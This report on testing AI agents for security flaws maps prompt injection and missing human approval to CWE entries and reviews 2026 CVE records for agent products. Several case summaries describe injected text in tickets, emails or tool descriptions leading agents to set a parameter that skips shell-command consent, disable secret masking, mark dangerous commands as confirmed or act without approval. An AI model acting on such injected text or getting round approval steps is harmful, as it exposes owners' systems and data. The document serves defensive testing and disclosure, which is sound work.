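The most useful change for agents is to CWE-356, which is outside View 1448 in version 4.20. The entry used to cover user interfaces that failed to warn people about unsafe actions. MITRE now calls it *Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action*, a base weakness that people may use to label real vulnerabilities. Radical Notion's copy of the entry gives "Human-in-the-Loop" as an alternative name. A product now has this weakness if a human should authorise some security-critical behaviour but the product does not properly consult the user or a proxy for the user.

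A proxy can be an approval dialogue or a policy set in advance, so an agent that acts without asking is not necessarily flawed. The owner may have decided that the agent can post comments freely but needs approval to change code. The tester should get that policy in writing before the test, then look for ways around it. Without a written policy, a finding of "missing approval" may only be the tester's opinion about how much freedom the agent should have.

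### What people file under prompt injection

CWE-1427 names a mistake in a product, while "prompt injection" names an attack. MITRE accepts the second as an alternative term for the first, but notes that the attack may succeed "due to this weakness or other weaknesses". The mapping note for CWE-1427 asks people to make sure that the flaw involves improper neutralization while the product builds a prompt. It lists three situations in which the root cause might be different:

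- The product inadvertently included sensitive information.
- It built the prompt from a third-party source that it should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect injection.
- The case is one of jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to ignore its restrictions.

The note doesn't specify which CWE number to use for indirect injection, which is usually the main concern when testing an agent. The CVE record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source project, offers one answer. It lists CWE-1427 together with CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. That pairing seems sensible when a product mixes third-party text with its owner's instructions.

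People who file CVE records use CWE-1427 more freely than the note suggests. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* counted 32 records under CWE-1427 in early December 2026. Seventeen of them, published between May and December 2026, have descriptions there or on the page of the same title at vuln.today, a vulnerability data aggregator. Fifteen of the 17 involve prompts, and at least nine of those describe indirect injection.

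The other two have no visible connection with language models. In one, a user of the IBM i operating system could gain administrator privileges because a program called a library without specifying its location. In the second, an attacker could make an installer from Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment, load the wrong file. Both look like cases of CWE-427, uncontrolled search path element, in which a program searches for a file in a place that an attacker can control, so someone probably entered 1427 instead of 427.

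The Johnson Controls mistake also appears in the record's description, which begins with the official name of CWE-1427 and then says that the flaw allows search-order hijacking. A search for "LLM prompting" would therefore find the record, just as a search for the number does. On vuln.today, the summary describes the search-order problem correctly, but the page still lists it under prompt injection. Both flaws also have high severity scores, so they would appear near the top of a list sorted by severity.

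Two of the 15 prompt-related records are borderline. The first is for Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding environment, where an attacker's content could run commands if the agent repeated it to the user, but only with certain models. The record lists OS command injection as well as CWE-1427, and the main mistake seems to be in how the product handled the agent's reply. The second is for Lavish, an editor that runs a small web server on the user's machine. The server did not authenticate requests, so a malicious website could read local files and, in some cases, send prompts to an active agent. A conventional test of the server could have found this without involving the model.

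The Kiro record is a good reason to fix the model version in a test. It lists five affected models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek v3.2. A tester using a different model might have concluded that the product was safe.

The remaining records are more useful for designing tests than you would expect from their shared number. In several, the product had a safeguard that the model could turn off or bypass. Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's library of tools for agents, normally asked for a person's consent before running a shell command. But the shell tool accepted a parameter that skipped this step, and an attacker's text could lead the model to set that parameter. In the same library, a crafted prompt could disable the masking of passwords and keys. MoviePilot, a media-library manager, had a list of forbidden commands, which the model could bypass by marking a dangerous command as confirmed.

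OpenHuman, a desktop agent, had a different gap in its approval step. It treated tool calls made outside an interactive chat as already authorised. An attacker could email a connected account, and a background process would later read the message and could act on it without asking the user for approval. Testers who attack only through the chat window would miss this. OpenHuman also passed tool descriptions from outside MCP servers directly to the model, while its injection detector screened only the user's messages.

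Two other products, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, let the model run commands without an approval step or a list of permitted commands. Vibe-Trading ran them with full administrator rights. Their records list only CWE-1427, but fixing only the prompt would leave the shell tool just as dangerous. If the developers meant the tool to accept any command, command injection isn't quite the right label either. CWE-356 better describes the missing approval, and CWE-250 better describes the excessive rights.

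The record for nnU-Net, a medical-imaging project, describes the setup closest to the example deployment. Its maintainers used an agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub. The workflow placed each issue's title and body directly into the prompt, and the agent had permission to comment and change labels. Any logged-in GitHub user could open an issue that steered the agent into other actions on the repository. The example company's agent also reads tickets from outsiders, so its testers could start with a similar attack.

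Severity is also hard to judge from the number alone. Ten of the 15 prompt-related records have a CVSS 4.0 score, which rates technical severity from 0 to 10, and their scores range from 2.1 to 8.7. The lowest is for a flaw in a tool from Vikunja, a task manager, where the attacker must be a project member with write access. MITRE calls the consequences of CWE-1427 entirely contextual. They can range from an offensive reply to remote code execution, depending on what the model is connected to.

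A tester searching for known flaws should read each description before including a record, and should not use the number of results to measure how common prompt injection is. Searching for CWE-1427 alone will also miss relevant records. For example, a flaw in an agent's file tool may carry only CWE-22, because the mistake doesn't involve a prompt. It is better to search for the product's name first and then use weakness numbers to sort the results.

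### What CVE rankings and code scans add

The annual CWE Top 25 gives a broader comparison than the CVE records for a single CWE. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that SQL injection ranked second in the 2025 edition and missing authorization rose five places to fourth. Path traversal, OS command injection and code injection were also in the top ten. The ranking is based on how common each weakness is in CVE records and its average severity, although CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) describes the list as the most critical weaknesses that adversaries exploit. The list covers all kinds of software and depends on the accuracy of the records' CWE labels, so it should only slightly influence which weaknesses an agent test covers.

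Published CVEs also reflect where researchers chose to look. A path traversal is easy to demonstrate and has a familiar name, so it may be more likely to get a CVE than a confusing permission error in a company's private agent.

Static analysis avoids that bias by examining code directly, but its findings still need checking. An analyser might flag a line that joins a folder name to a path supplied by a caller. The line is a vulnerability only if an attacker can influence the path, no earlier check blocks the dangerous values, and the tool's account can open a file that the attacker should not see. The analyser may be unable to establish any of these conditions. For example, the same flagged line could appear in a server running in an empty container with no secrets and in one running on a developer's laptop.

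Static analysis can also miss flaws. An unsafe function leaves a recognisable pattern in the code, but a missing permission check doesn't, and the analyser has no information about which users the company meant to exclude. If a study based on static analysis found few cases of missing authorization, that would be weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### A ranked shortlist

This order is a judgement for an agent that reads outside content and can use tools. It is based first on whether a weakness could let hostile text cause serious harm, then on how often the weakness appears in the evidence and how reliably a tester can check for it.

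| Rank | Weakness | Reason for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing authorization (CWE-862) | It determines what an attacker can reach after an injection succeeds. Testers can check it by calling the tools directly, without depending on the model's mood that day. |
| 2 | Prompt injection (CWE-1427) | It gives an outsider a route to the tools. Testers need it to show that someone with no direct access could exploit the other flaws. |
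| 3 | OS command injection (CWE-78), with argument injection (CWE-88) and code injection (CWE-94) | Success may give the attacker control of the machine. In Vibe-Trading, MoviePilot and Strands Agents Tools, hostile text could lead to commands running on the host. |
| 4 | Path traversal (CWE-22) | File tools are common, and path traversal was in the top ten of the 2025 CWE Top 25. |
| 5 | Missing user interaction (CWE-356) | Several recent agents had approval steps that the model could skip or that did not cover background work. |
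| 6 | Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) | Excess access makes every other flaw worse, and comparing an account's permissions with its task is cheap. |
| 7 | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | An agent that fetches web pages may be able to reach internal services that the attacker can't. |
| 8 | Improper validation of AI output (CWE-1426) | It covers harmful output that has no narrower label, including replies that leak data when another program displays them. |

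Missing authorization ranks above prompt injection here, although prompt injection is better known. A determined tester will probably find some wording that misleads the model, so reporting only that is of little use to the client. Evidence of whether the tools would have blocked the harmful action is more useful. None of the CWE-1427 records that vuln.today lists is in KEV, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. That isn't evidence of safety, especially for privately built agents, but it is another reason not to spend the whole test on injection.

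The order of the tests should depend on the agent's tools. An agent that only reads files needs little testing for command injection, while SQL injection should be near the top for one that writes database queries. The tests should include cross-site scripting if the agent's replies appear in a web page, and unsafe deserialization if the agent loads model files or saved data from other people. CWE-1039 can usually wait unless the agent acts on images or sound, and CWE-1434 can usually wait unless outsiders can change the model's settings.

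The example agent has no general shell or web-fetching tool, so its testers can drop server-side request forgery and focus the command tests on the arguments passed to Git. Missing authorization, path traversal and unnecessary privileges are all relevant to the first harm in the scope, the leak from the deployment repository. Argument injection best matches the second, the overwritten file. The third harm, in which one customer's ticket changes the answer to another customer, combines prompt injection with shared memory. In version 4.20, View 1448 had no good entry for shared memory, so the testers should add CWE-653, improper isolation or compartmentalization, which is a closer fit.

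## What a CVE record proves about an agent product

Once testers have chosen which kinds of mistake to look for, they can check CVE records to see whether anyone has already reported one in the products they are testing. A record doesn't prove that a deployment is in danger, and the lack of one doesn't prove that a product is safe, though people often draw these conclusions.

### The Kiro Web record

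The record for the Kiro Web flaw, which affected Amazon's hosted coding environment only with certain models, is worth reading closely because Amazon filled in most of the fields. CIRCL republishes the record, CVE-2026-136267, with these main entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Published |
| Assigner | Amazon |
| Dates | Reserved on 24 November 2026, published on 25 November |
| Affected product | Kiro Web, from 18 May to 30 October 2026 |
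| Weaknesses | OS command injection (CWE-78) and prompt injection (CWE-1427) |
| CVSS scores | 8.8 in version 3.1, 7.5 in version 4.0 |
| SSVC decision | Exploitation: none. Automatable: no. Technical impact: total |
| Reference | An Amazon security bulletin |
| Customer action | None required |

Amazon wrote nearly all of this. It is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, so it can assign identifiers to flaws in them. The record credits no finder. It is probably reliable, because Amazon has little reason to invent a flaw in its own service, but the record, the bulletin and CIRCL's copy all come from the same source.

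CVE records for installed software normally list affected version numbers. The Kiro Web record lists dates because Amazon runs the service and updates it centrally. The structured field includes 30 October in the affected range, but the description places the flaw "before" that date, a difference that could matter to someone searching a log.

The publication dates can also mislead. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* measures a CVE's "disclosure gap" as the number of days between reservation and publication. By that measure, Amazon's gap was one day, but the affected range ended 26 days before publication, and the flaw had been present since May.

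The two CVSS scores for the same flaw differ. In both versions, Amazon rated the attack as possible over a network, without an account, if a user takes some action. Version 4.0 also includes a rating for whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target, and Amazon indicated that it does. The condition is most likely the choice of model. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) shows another Amazon record, for the installed product Kiro IDE, with the same version 4.0 ratings, except that the attack needs no such condition. That record's score is 8.6, so the condition lowers the score by 1.1 points. A test report should give the CVSS version and the individual ratings with the score.

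The SSVC decision is the only outside contribution. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a method for deciding how urgently to act on a flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the SSVC entries about 80 minutes after publication. They mean that CISA knew of no attacks or public demonstration, did not think attackers could readily automate the attack, and expected a successful attacker to gain full control of the affected component. By contrast, CISA marked a prompt injection flaw in REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant, as having a public proof of concept.

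The note that customers don't need to do anything means they have no patch to install. It doesn't show whether anyone ran commands in a particular subscriber's environment between May and October. A subscriber who used one of the affected models could ask Amazon, check any logs, and replace passwords or keys stored in the environment if the answer is still unclear.

The most important condition for a tester is the choice of model, which appears only in the description. Amazon lists the models there after the words "such as", so the list may be incomplete. The record format lets an assigner attach a scenario to each score, but Amazon entered only "GENERAL". A scanner that matches product names and dates would therefore miss the condition.

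A test that excludes the model could miss the flaw. If users can choose among several models, testers should try each one or list those they skipped. Customers can't test the old service later, so such a gap is permanent.

### Four claims that people run together

The statement that an agent "has a CVE" can mean any of the following, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | The Kiro Web case |
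|---|---|---|
| Someone disclosed a flaw | A published record with a public reference | Amazon published both |
| This version is affected | The affected range, checked against the vendor's advisory and the version in use | The service was affected from May to October, but the current service is not |
| An attacker can reach the flaw in this deployment | The configuration, and preferably a test that starts with the attacker's access | It depends on the model and on whether the agent read outside content |
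| Attackers have exploited the flaw | Reports of real attacks or, for one organisation, its own logs | CISA knew of no attacks on the day of publication |

A CVE identifier alone doesn't even prove that a vulnerability has been disclosed. An identifier can be reserved, published or rejected, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024*. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* cites two identifiers from 2026 whose records it marks as unpublished or under review. A CNA can also reject a published record, for example after deciding that no vulnerability exists. Open WebUI's *AI summaries of rejected CVEs* warns that AI-written summaries can still recommend an upgrade after a rejection. Testers should check the state in the record itself and look for a "disputed" tag.

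Version data can be wrong too. In the Kiro IDE record that Lutra Security shows, the description puts the flaw in versions before 0.11, while the version field covers all versions below 11. A scanner that relied on the field would flag version 0.11.133, which the flaw does not affect. GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) gives an update date of 20 October, so Amazon may have corrected the field since. The range for the example deployment's Git server had a similar but smaller discrepancy.

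Even a correct version match may not matter in a given deployment. AWS (2026) describes a flaw in kiro-cli, Kiro's command-line tool, that let text fed into the program answer the program's approval prompt. If a team runs the affected version but never feeds it outside text, an outsider has no obvious route to the flaw. In another bulletin, AWS (2026) reports that Kiro IDE left a file of login tokens readable by other users of the same machine. That flaw affects macOS and Linux, so a Windows user with the same version can ignore it.

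Testing is usually the best evidence of reachability. If a ticket makes the example company's agent read the deployment repository, that proves reachability. Failed attempts are weaker evidence because the model's answers vary.

Evidence of exploitation often takes time to appear. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* looks for it up to 90 days after publication, whereas CISA recorded its Kiro Web decision on the day of publication. An entry of "none" therefore needs rechecking. KEV, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, can show that attackers have used a flaw somewhere, but not whether they used it against the organisation reading the list. A penetration test can't show that either, because it demonstrates only what an attacker could do.

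### Who decides that a flaw gets an identifier

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 CNAs in August 2026. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier. This is often the product's supplier. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or fails to respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier.

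A researcher has less leverage while the flaw is still private. If the supplier decides that no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure. The August 2026 rules removed one obstacle, because a CNA that accepts requests only under terms that restrict assignment or publication now effectively gives up its right to act on them first.

The CVE Program developed its position on AI more gradually. In January 2025, its AI Working Group was trying to clarify when AI-related flaws should receive identifiers (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, January 2025). The Program published the group's post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, on 18 February (CVE Program, 2025). By October, the group had drafted a playbook covering problems including prompt injection and unsafe model loading. The group emphasised that most issues arise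 in applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

Under the CVE Program's operational rules, CNAs may not use technology type as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID. The rules list cloud services and AI as examples, and the 2024 version already included this provision. An agent flaw can therefore qualify if it meets the Program's ordinary definition of a vulnerability. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's file should qualify, but one that only produces a rude answer generally should not.

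Several general rules matter more for agents than the one that mentions AI. CNAs should not normally treat the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, which probably rules out most injections worded to get past a filter. They should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes. If an agent has access to every folder by default, the vendor may have a vulnerability to disclose, but there will probably be no record if the customer grants that access by following clear instructions, even though the danger may be the same.

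The rules also advise against assigning CVE identifiers for products that were never publicly available. The example company's own agent program is one such product, but mcp-server-git is not.

### Why records are missing

Vendors differ in whether they publish CVE records for flaws in hosted services. OpenAI, a CNA, generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, but generally does not reserve them for server-side issues (OpenAI, 2025). Amazon published the Kiro Web record even though customers had nothing to install, so the same kind of flaw could add to Amazon's CVE total and leave OpenAI's unchanged.

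The CVE rules recommend disclosure and assignment when someone other than the supplier needs to take action or assess the risk. A customer whose files an attacker could have reached needs to assess the risk even after the vendor has fixed the flaw, so Amazon's practice is more useful to that customer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's approach still has some merit, because a long list of flaws that only the vendor can fix may distract people who have patches to install.

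CNAs must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to a CVE record if all its known products exist only as fully hosted services. Kiro Web appears to meet this condition, but its record lacks the tag, so a search that relies on the tag would miss the record.

Vendors can also decide which flaws are important enough to receive a CVE identifier. OpenAI assigns identifiers only to exploitable flaws that it considers important security issues, and excludes misconfigurations and extra layers of defence. Its policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so a flaw that its own staff find and fix may never appear in the catalogue.

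The CVE rules allow suppliers to fix some vulnerabilities without disclosing them. They recommend an identifier when a vulnerability is public or likely to become public, and forbid CNAs to assign one to a flaw that nobody intends to disclose. They also recommend disclosing flaws that could cause significant harm, but often only the supplier can judge which flaws those are. Independent testing doesn't always make up for this. The IBM team that tested two proprietary agents in 2025 described serious flaws but didn't name the products, so a buyer can't match the findings to any CVE record.

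Open-source projects leave more evidence. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that a search for CVEs related to MCP servers returned 116 entries, of which 35 directly concerned open-source servers. The researchers found another 18 valid reports only by reading the projects' issue threads, about a third of the 53 vulnerabilities in the final set. A tester who searches only CVE records could miss a flaw that a project's maintainers have discussed in public.

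A vendor may also attribute the behaviour to the model. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs reports of them to a separate channel. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally apply to applications and frameworks. It considers susceptibility to hostile input a statistical property of the model that the application's design has to compensate for.

The Kiro Web case partly supports NVIDIA's view. Only certain models triggered the flaw, but Amazon could fix the product without changing any of them, and the CVE record lists the product as affected. Problems arise when nobody accepts responsibility for the combination of product and model. The application developer can blame the model for following a hostile instruction, while the model's developer can treat the same event as a jailbreak outside its CVE policy. An attacker can then reach the customer's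 data through a flaw that has no CVE identifier.

Some vendors give researchers no obvious place to report a problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a disclosure channel. Only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities, and model providers were the most likely to do so. Many application providers, including those that sell agents, had generic policies that did not address AI security.

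Excess permissions in a company's own setup usually get no CVE record either. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* proposes that organisations keep their own record of such gaps, with each gap's owner, its period of exposure and proof that the fix reduced the agent's authority. This is sensible because no outside body will record the gaps for them.

### The catalogue in late 2026

The number of CVE records has grown quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) counted 327,000 in spring 2026, including 18,247 from the first months of the year, about 28% more than in the same period of 2025. FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast 50,000 new records for the year, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135.

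Those forecasts may be too low. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by August, and CIRCL's page listed 10,299 records for VulnCheck, a security company, in the 180 days to early December.

At an online forum in July, speakers told the CVE Program (2026) that AI tools were producing more reports, including many duplicates and false positives. Gamblin argued there that CVE exists to name flaws, so growth in the catalogue is not a sign of disaster. The Program has started a pilot in which developers of frontier AI models may assign identifiers to flaws they find in certain other suppliers' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* tells participants not to assign an identifier if the only exposed installations are unsupported or lack real-world security relevance.

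CNAs reserve CVE numbers in advance, publish them out of order and must reject those they don't use, so CVE-2026-136267 isn't the 136,267th record of 2026. IBM's record for a flaw in its IBM i operating system has a lower number, 124158, but IBM published it eight days after the Kiro Web record. The year in an identifier may also differ from the year of publication, since a CNA may reserve an identifier in one year and publish it in the next.

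Growth in CVE submissions has reduced independent checking of the records. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to aim to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, could not keep up even though it processed about 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws listed in KEV, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software designated as critical (MeriTalk, *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*, 2026).

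NIST still lists all other CVE records but does not schedule them for analysis. It moved the unprocessed backlog from before March 2026 into the same group. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. A small open-source MCP server will often fall outside the priority groups. For such a product, a blank field in the NVD means only that nobody at NIST has analysed the record, and the available score may be the vendor's own. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record.

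More changes may follow. Edwards reported that NIST asked the public in August for ideas on modernising the database. In September CISA published a plan to improve CVE data. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical because the plan did not address software identifiers and gave no baseline measurements. Without consistent product names, even a well-written record may not match the software in a company's inventory.

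The Program's funding and legal position have also been in question. In early 2025, a US government contracting failure caused a crisis that made some experts doubt its future. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reported that by August officials were warning Congress against rules that would stop the Program from adapting.

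European databases offer some protection if the US system falters. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Vulnerability Database, and GCVE is a separate system with its own identifiers. But their entries aren't necessarily independent evidence. GCVE's entry for the Kiro IDE flaw has a GCVE number but takes its contents from the CVE list, so it doesn't corroborate the CVE record.

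### What the number of records can support

A lack of CVE records is evidence that an agent product is secure only if people have looked for flaws in it. That is doubtful for a new agent or a hosted one whose code outsiders can't read. Even a thorough search finds some flaws more easily than others. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, memory-handling mistakes are the easiest for AI to find because the program crashes or an automatic checker responds. An agent that sends a file to the wrong customer doesn't crash, so neither a person nor an AI gets such an easy signal that something is wrong.

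The argument also depends on people reporting what they found and a CNA publishing it. Neither is safe to assume, because only 64% of the AI vendors in the 2025 study offered a disclosure channel, and a major vendor generally excludes server-side flaws.

Then the buyer has to find the records. CNAs must give a flaw in shared code a single identifier, even if many products contain that code, and the record may be under the component's name. The example company's agent has no CVE record of its own, so a search for its name would return nothing, even though it depends on a Git server with known flaws.

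Finally, a CVE record is useful evidence only if it covers the kinds of flaw that matter in the deployment. Even a perfect set of records for the product would leave out a customer's decision to connect the agent to the customer's own payroll system.

A low CVE count is therefore weak evidence of security. It has some value for a widely used product if outsiders have tested it and the vendor discloses flaws in its hosted services, but very little for a new product and almost none for a privately built agent.

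A large number of CVE records doesn't prove that a product is insecure, either. Kiro had at least seven in 2026, but they cover the installed editor, the command-line tool and the hosted service. Amazon had a fix for each flaw, so a current installation may contain none of them. The total also partly reflects Amazon's willingness to publish records, as the Kiro Web record shows.

A product's CVE count also depends on counting rules. CNAs should give separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently, so two mistakes in one feature may produce two records. A count by assigner is even less informative, since GitHub and VulnCheck publish thousands of records largely because they assign identifiers for other people's products.

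A large number of disclosures also does not mean there were many attacks. At the July forum, Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use.

The contents of the records are more informative than their number. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) describes malicious folder names that could run commands when a user opened a project in Kiro IDE. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes a similar danger from a crafted project directory, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes one from the name of a colour theme. In CVE-2026-10591, the agent could write a file that would run when someone next opened the folder. These four records suggest a recurring problem with opening projects, although each has a fix. A team testing Kiro IDE could reasonably start by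 opening a hostile project in the current version.

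## Turning a component inventory into a list of tests

A deployment may contain dozens of packages, services and tools, and a tester can't read every CVE record that might concern one of them. An inventory narrows the search to products that are present. Errors in the inventory or the lookup carry over into the search results, and both steps are harder to get right for agents.

### The method in OWASP's Appendix E

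The OWASP AI Testing Guide is an open guide led by Matteo Meucci and Marco Morana. OWASP lists it as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. *owasp-ai-testing*, mastepanoski's set of instructions for helping AI agents run the guide's tests, dates version 1 to November 2025.

Under Appendix E's method, the tester lists the components in scope and the technologies behind each one, such as a database or web framework. The tester then finds the CVEs for those technologies and works out how an attacker would probably exploit them. If a later test exposes a flaw, the tester traces it to a CWE root cause and then to a fix. For example, if a file tool opens a forbidden folder, the tester traces the flaw to path traversal (CWE-22), and the usual fix is to check the final path before opening anything.

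The components come from SAIF, Google's Secure AI Framework, which divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. OWASP's repository lists 32 tests for the guide, in four groups with the same names. This division helps testers who think of an AI system as a model with a chat window, because much of the software that an attacker can exploit is elsewhere.

Agents and plugins share one row in the appendix, which is too coarse for planning an agent test. In the example deployment, that row would hold the agent program, the Git server and the agent's connection to the ticket tracker. The company wrote the agent program but downloaded the Git server, which runs under its own account. Testers should split the row until each new row has one owner, one version and one account.

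Four of the guide's tests suit this row particularly well: those for indirect prompt injection, the limits on an agent's behaviour, plugins that cross their boundaries and misuse of an agent's capabilities. Testers can run all four on a component with no CVE record, so an empty CVE column is no reason to skip a row.

### Identifiers that belong to other products

The appendix includes an example table that pairs technologies with CVE identifiers. Official records for four identifiers in a reposted copy of that table name different products in all four cases:

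| Identifier | Technology in the table | Product in the official record |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-42793 | Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs | JetBrains TeamCity, which builds and tests software |
| CVE-2023-48022 | Milvus, a vector database | Anyscale Ray, which spreads computing jobs over many machines |
| CVE-2023-27533 | FastAPI, a Python web framework | curl, a program and library for transferring data |
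| CVE-2022-36449 | Twilio's software kit for messaging | Arm's driver for its Mali graphics processors |

These four don't establish an error rate for the rest of the table. OWASP may also have corrected its text, so testers should compare the current Appendix E with the CVE records before using it.

The Airflow error is probably the most disruptive. GCVE describes the listed CVE as a flaw that lets an attacker bypass TeamCity's login and run code on the server. The flaw has been in KEV, the US list of exploited vulnerabilities, since October 2023, and ransomware campaigns are known to have used it. In MITRE's *CVE-2023-42793*, CISA rates exploitation as active and the technical impact as total. A tester who trusted the table would therefore test for this flaw first in an Airflow deployment. The attack would fail because TeamCity isn't there, and the tester might report that Airflow had resisted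 a known exploit, even though nobody had looked up Airflow's own flaws.

A wrong pairing also hides the flaw from people who run the affected product. A company that looks up Ray won't find a flaw listed under Milvus. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* describes remote code execution through Ray's job submission interface and marks the record as disputed. The vendor's position is that the documentation already restricts Ray to a strictly controlled network. The dispute suggests testing whether anyone outside that network can submit a job to Ray.

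The other two errors would mislead a team in different ways. MITRE's *CVE-2023-27533* (2023) describes a flaw in curl versions before 8.0 that affects communication over TELNET, an old remote-login protocol. A server that runs FastAPI may well have curl installed, so the vulnerability could be present by coincidence, but upgrading FastAPI wouldn't remove it. NVD's *CVE-2022-36449* describes a driver flaw that lets an unprivileged user reach memory the system has already freed. It affects only machines with the right graphics processor, and updating a messaging kit wouldn't fix it.

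A tester could easily catch all these mistakes by opening the record and comparing the product, version and description with the inventory before writing a test.

### A safer procedure

The following procedure keeps OWASP's idea of working from components to tests but adds checks between the inventory and the attack.

1. Collect a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components and their versions, and compare it with what is running.
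2. Record the exact version of each component and where it came from.
3. Look up vulnerability records under every name the component might have, and read the descriptions.
4. Look for a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, in which a supplier states whether a given CVE affects its product.
5. Establish reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get input to the vulnerable code in this deployment.
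6. Confirm the flaw safely, on a copy with planted data.
7. Identify the CWE behind the flaw and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the deployment.
8. Write a test case that another tester could repeat, with a starting account, an action and a result that counts as failure.
9. Repeat the test after the fix, and check that legitimate use still works.

Most candidate CVEs should drop out during steps 2 to 5, before any attacks begin. The tester should record the reason for dropping each one, because a later change to the deployment can make that reason false.

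The procedure covers only known flaws, so components with no records still need the tests for weakness classes, including the agent program the example company wrote.

### Where agent inventories fail

An SBOM usually lists the components that software contained when it was built. An agent may load more components later, when it starts or while it is working. Some agent configurations name an MCP server without specifying a version, and a launcher downloads the current version at start-up. The version that runs a week after the test can then differ from the tested one, even if the company's files haven't changed.

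Containers, which package a program with everything it needs, can cause the opposite problem. *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145, CVE-2025-68144, and CVE-2025-68143 in mcp-server-git*, from Geordie AI, reports that the official Docker image of the Git server still held version 0.6.2 and had not changed since about June 2025. A company could upgrade the package on its machines and still have the old copy running in a container. Geordie AI sells agent security, and the image may have changed since the report. Any team can check its own image in a few minutes.

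A client of a remote MCP server can list the server's tools but not the packages behind them, and the operator can replace the software without telling anyone. The inventory should therefore record the operator, address and date, and mark the version as unknown. An invented or assumed version is worse than a gap because a scanner will process it as if it were correct.

People also change agents in ways that a software team may not notice. A developer can add a server to the configuration on a laptop, and an employee can authorise a connector to a mailbox. A package scanner may miss tool descriptions and system prompts, which affect what an agent does but aren't packages. It may also miss the change when a vendor quietly points a model name at a newer version.

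For a runtime inventory, the tester starts the test copy and records each running process, its start-up command and its account. The tester then asks every connected server for its list of tools and logs the addresses that the agent contacts during ordinary tasks. Repeating these steps at the end of the test shows whether anything changed. The inventory will still miss a tool that loads only for an unusual task, so the tester should also read the code or configuration that decides which tools to load.

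The tool list can also reveal a wrong version number. The maintainers fixed CVE-2025-68143, which the example company has avoided, by removing the `git_init` tool in version 2025.9.25. If the company's server still offers that tool, either the inventory is wrong or the agent is connected to another copy of the server.

### Looking up the Git server

The example company runs mcp-server-git 2025.9.25, which has two known flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) is the official record of one, which lets a caller overwrite files. The server's `git_diff` and `git_checkout` functions passed a caller's values straight to Git's command line. Git treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one such option makes Git write its output to a file the caller chooses.

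MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-68145, describes a missing check that lets a tool call reach outside the repository to which an administrator has restricted the server.

A scanner that looks for exact name matches could miss these records, because the company's inventory lists "mcp-server-git" while both records list the product as "servers", after the collection of programs it belongs to. The NVD entry for CVE-2025-68145, reproduced by GCVE (2025), uses a third name, "model_context_protocol_servers", so the scanner could miss that too.

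Databases organised by software package avoid this problem, though they may be late. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026) list the two flaws under the name that Python developers use to install the server. Both entries date from 7 July 2026, more than six months after the CVE records. A tool that relied only on the PYSEC collection would have missed both flaws until then, although GitHub's advisories had covered the package since December. Testers should search at least two databases and record the date of each search.

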